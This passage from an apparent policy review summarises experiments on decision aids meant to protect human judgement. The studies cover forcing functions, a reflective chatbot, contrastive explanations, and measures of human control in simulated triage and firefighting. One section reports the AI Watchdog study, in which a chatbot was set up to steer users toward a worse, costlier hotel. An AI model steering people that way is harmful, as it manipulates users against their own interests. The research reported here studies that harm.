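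Any system that presents options has to select, order and word them. Jonker and colleagues' design at least lets the user challenge these choices, since the principles are part of the shared knowledge base and the log records changes to it. The program could also ask users what they mean by fairness before it shows the menu. To measure how much the menu still steered people, the city could randomise the order of the principles and their accompanying examples, then check whether officers' choices followed the order.

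## Do aids designed to provoke reflection protect human judgement?

Nobody appears to have tested the full loop that Jonker and colleagues propose, but researchers have tested simpler ways to make people think before they follow an aid. Some designs make users answer first or wait for the advice. Others present questions, warnings, or explanations of a mistake the user is likely to make. These designs might protect the accuracy of a decision, its independence from the aid, the user's skill without the aid, or the user's sense of responsibility. A design that protects one of these may not protect the others.

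### Answering before seeing the advice

The analysts in the farming study usually heard the agent's view before forming their own, so an obvious remedy is to ask for their view first. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

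Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions on AI advice with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Two designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, one made them wait thirty seconds for it, and one made them click a button to see it.

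When the AI was wrong, participants using the immediate designs followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People who had no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so forcing prevented a little under half of the loss in accuracy from bad advice.

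Accuracy across all the questions, though, was practically the same, at 56 and 57 per cent. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so catching those extra errors should have added nearly five points. Participants in the forcing designs probably also rejected some good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a short delay.

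Public officials often work in the opposite order, starting from the aid's rating. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only confirm or change its rating and never record a separate view of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that they disagree with the system 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

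Agudo and colleagues simulated this arrangement in two experiments, in which members of the public judged defendants' guilt from witness testimony. Judging guilt is closer to the work of a benefits office than choosing ingredients is. In the first experiment, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony in one case out of three. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw them before giving their own judgement. But an assessment cannot influence a judgement that participants record before seeing it, so the harder test is whether they keep that judgement afterwards.

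### Warnings and written replies

Later evidence on forcing is mixed. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, mentions findings that forcing can worsen automation bias and that doctors get tired of alerts. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested whether extra effort helps in a longer conversation. In this preregistered experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot set up to steer them, for example towards a lower-rated, more expensive hotel.

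Participants without any protection followed the steered recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. A simple warning at the relevant moment reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. With thirty people in each group, the experiment can't show whether the written reply weakened the warning, but it gives no reason to think it helped.

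Four-fifths of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who got the simple warning reported no greater awareness of manipulation than anyone else. The warning made people less dependent on the chatbot, perhaps by making them depend on the warning instead. *AI Watchdog* acknowledges that such a monitor is itself "a second layer of persuasion" and calls for independent audits of it.

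### A chatbot that asks instead of answering

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies psychology to public policy, compared a chatbot that gives answers with one that encourages reflection. Its trial, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), had 3,793 British and American participants in four groups. The first group had no chatbot, the second could open one if they wished, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had the same requirement, but BIT had told their chatbot to ask questions instead of giving answers, much like a Socratic assistant.

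Each test had two versions, and the gap between their answers measured the bias. In the sunk-cost test, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. More people kept the hotel if they had paid the full price than if they had paid only a deposit. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Those in bold differed significantly from the gap in the group without a chatbot.

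| | No chatbot | Optional | Required | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 | 23 | **16** | 24 |
| Outcome bias: rejecting the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 | 26 | **10** | 25 |
| Decoy: abandoning the cheap option once a pointless one appears | 10 | **18** | **30** | 17 |
| Trolley problem: accepting the lever but not the push | 71 | 66 | 67 | **56** |
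| Finished the trial attentively | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Median time (minutes:seconds) | 5:59 | 7:20 | 9:49 | 9:48 |

The required chatbot, which gave people answers, reduced two of the biases in the table and greatly reduced a third, anchoring. But it made the decoy effect worse. BIT does not know exactly why. One possible cause, seen in user testing, is that the chatbot could correctly identify the decoy and then recommend the option the decoy was there to promote.

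The reflective chatbot had a significant effect only on the trolley problem. BIT suggests that it led people to notice the similarity between pulling the lever and pushing a man off the bridge, and so to judge the two cases more consistently. But the published regression appears to use each person's answer to whichever case they saw first, before they had seen the other. It implies that the share of people who accepted pushing the man rose from about 14 to 27 per cent, while acceptance of pulling the lever hardly changed. This shift towards utilitarian answers is not necessarily an improvement because, as BIT notes, someone who objects to using a person as a means has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

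### How dropout can imitate a benefit

The uneven dropout makes all these results less certain. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but a comparison at the end is fair only if the same kinds of people stay in each group.

Suppose each group starts with 50 patient and 50 impatient people. A bias misleads 20 per cent of the patient people and 60 per cent of the impatient ones, and the chatbot doesn't change this. Suppose also that only impatient people leave, 6 from the group without a chatbot and 35 from the reflective group. The bias then misleads 39 per cent of those who remain in the first group and 29 per cent in the second. The chatbot would seem to have cut the bias by ten percentage points, although it had only driven impatient people away. Dropout can also hide a real benefit, if the people who leave are the ones the chatbot would have helped most.

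BIT found that people who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income than those who left. It then calculated how each result would change if those who left had responded in the way least favourable to that result. In that case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. A benefits officer cannot drop out of the job, but could type a meaningless message to get past the chatbot. The trial's results for those who stayed would not show how often that happens.

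BIT also removed the chatbot and gave everyone new questions about sunk costs and decoys. The groups no longer differed significantly, so there was no evidence that the required chatbot's helpful effect on the sunk cost question or its harmful effect on the decoy question lasted.

### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, wanted an aid that would improve people's own skill at the task. Most explanations list the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compares that choice with the one the user would probably have made, and covers only the differences between them.

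The study's 628 participants recommended exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. For her, the contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely human choice with a model trained on other people's unaided answers. Participants did five tasks alone, fourteen with their group's form of assistance, and five more alone.

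In the final unaided tasks, after adjustment for earlier scores, people who had received contrastive explanations were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those who had received ordinary explanations and 32 per cent for those who had never had AI. The eight-point gap between the two kinds of explanation is good evidence that an explanation's content affects learning. The comparison with the group that never had AI is weaker evidence, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent from the AI groups but not from that group.

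Learning more did not make participants better at resisting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. Another group answered first and then read an argument that the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice 59 per cent of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that direct criticism of people's answers is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. This fits the innovation study, in which persuasive rationales increased agreement without improving decisions.

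In the benefits office, a contrastive explanation might read, "Many officers would open an inquiry because a payslip is missing, but this employer issues payslips late." That would teach a new officer something useful about evidence. The method is less suitable for judgement calls, because it treats the AI's answer as correct and the user's likely answer as a misconception. For example, an explanation of why officers are wrong to care more about rent than about public money would be an argument for one side.

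### Measuring control over moral decisions

Two studies involving TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested morally sensitive tasks directly. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, asked 21 people without medical training to act as doctors in a simulated pandemic. They had to allocate three intensive-care beds and six ward beds among sixteen patients and send the rest home. Participants first worked alone. Then, in random order, they took advice from an AI agent, divided the patients with it, or gave it instructions and let it decide every case. The researchers measured three kinds of control:

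- **Subjective control:** how much control participants felt they had, and how content they were with a sample of the decisions afterwards.
- **Normative control:** the share of decisions that a medical expert considered consistent with the ethical guidelines.
- **Moral control:** how well the decisions matched participants' own views on whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count.

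Decisions followed the guidelines most often when people divided the patients with the agent, next most often when it advised them, and less often when it decided alone. Participants also reported less moral load when the agent decided alone, meaning that they felt less burdened by difficult choices. This could relieve an overworked doctor, or it could mean that the doctor no longer feels responsible.

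The other two measures revealed little. Felt control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, although the paper's abstract states that participants could exercise more control when they took advice or divided the work. The moral-control score was close to zero even when participants decided alone and had no agent to control. Van den Bosch and colleagues think their method of asking about values was unsuitable. Guideline compliance is also an imperfect measure of control, because an agent that applies the guidelines can raise compliance without the person contributing anything.

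In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people supervise two firefighting robots in simulated burning buildings. Each robot estimated the moral sensitivity of decisions, such as whether to send firefighters in for an injured victim, and passed the more sensitive ones to the human. The less autonomous robot passed on 71 per cent of decisions and the more autonomous one 19 per cent. Participants could always take a decision back from a robot or return one to it.

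Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, considering it more ethical and sincere, but did not think it significantly more capable. They agreed more with how it divided the decisions, and their score for meaningful human control was higher. That score was each person's lowest on five measures, which were felt control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate interventions and a sense of moral responsibility.

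The type of explanation also affected how people divided the work with the robot. Some participants saw only the robot's estimate of moral sensitivity. Others saw which features had produced the estimate, or the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw the consequences took back more decisions from the robot, especially the most sensitive ones when working with the more autonomous robot, but their control score was no higher. The lowest component of the score was most often understanding of the robot, which a list of consequences does little to improve.

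The less autonomous robot scored higher on control partly because of how Verhagen and colleagues defined a correct intervention. Participants lost points if they failed to take back a sensitive decision from the more autonomous robot, whereas the less autonomous robot had already passed those decisions to them. The finding that consequences prompt people to take decisions back is more informative, because the researchers recorded what participants did. People accepted more responsibility, but the study did not test whether they then decided more wisely.

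### Choosing a remedy and paying for it

The benefits office would need different remedies for different parts of the work. A reliable adviser that simply gives its answer may be best for predicting incorrect payments. Officers deciding on a freeze could record a provisional view before seeing the score, which would at least show what they thought without it. Contrastive explanations could help train recruits to assess evidence. The screen could also show what a six-week freeze would probably do to the household, to encourage officers to take responsibility.

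A thirty-second delay on each of the officer's two hundred weekly files would take 100 minutes a week, about as long as the officer spends on eight files. Writing a provisional view of every file, at three minutes each, would take ten hours, a quarter of the working week. Writing one only for the twenty files with the most at stake would take an hour.

Users may also dislike the designs that protect their judgement. In the 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, people did worst with the designs they trusted and preferred most. In the 2025 experiment, those who answered before seeing the contrastive explanation felt less competent and less autonomous than those who saw it first. These findings, and users' high approval of potentially disempowering conversations, suggest that a city should not choose an aid by its satisfaction ratings. But people do not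 always prefer less involvement. Only 53 per cent of participants in the firefighting study noticed the difference between the robots, and of those, 58 per cent preferred the less autonomous robot and 29 per cent preferred the more autonomous one.

The benefits can be uneven too. In a 2021 study, forcing functions gave a larger benefit to people who enjoy effortful thinking, on the strictest measure of accuracy. People already inclined to consider other viewpoints also learned more from contrastive explanations. Such designs might therefore be least helpful to the officers who are most likely to defer to the aid.

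### What remains when the aid is gone

No trial described here measured whether an aid designed to provoke reflection improved people's moral reasoning after it was taken away. BIT removed the chatbot but did not repeat the trolley problem. The contrastive experiment tested people unaided, but only on exercise and within a single session. The experiment with chatbots as "thinking partners" came closest, because participants later handled a dilemma without AI, but it measured how important they considered various values rather than how well they reasoned.

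A modified version of the triage study could supply much of the missing test. Its participants began with a round on their own, and the researchers could add a second solo round at the end and a third some weeks later. They could add a morally relevant fact to some of the patients' files, such as that the patient is a small child's only carer, and record who noticed it and whether it affected their reasons, instead of looking for correct answers. A comparison group that did every round without the agent would show how much of any improvement came from practice alone.
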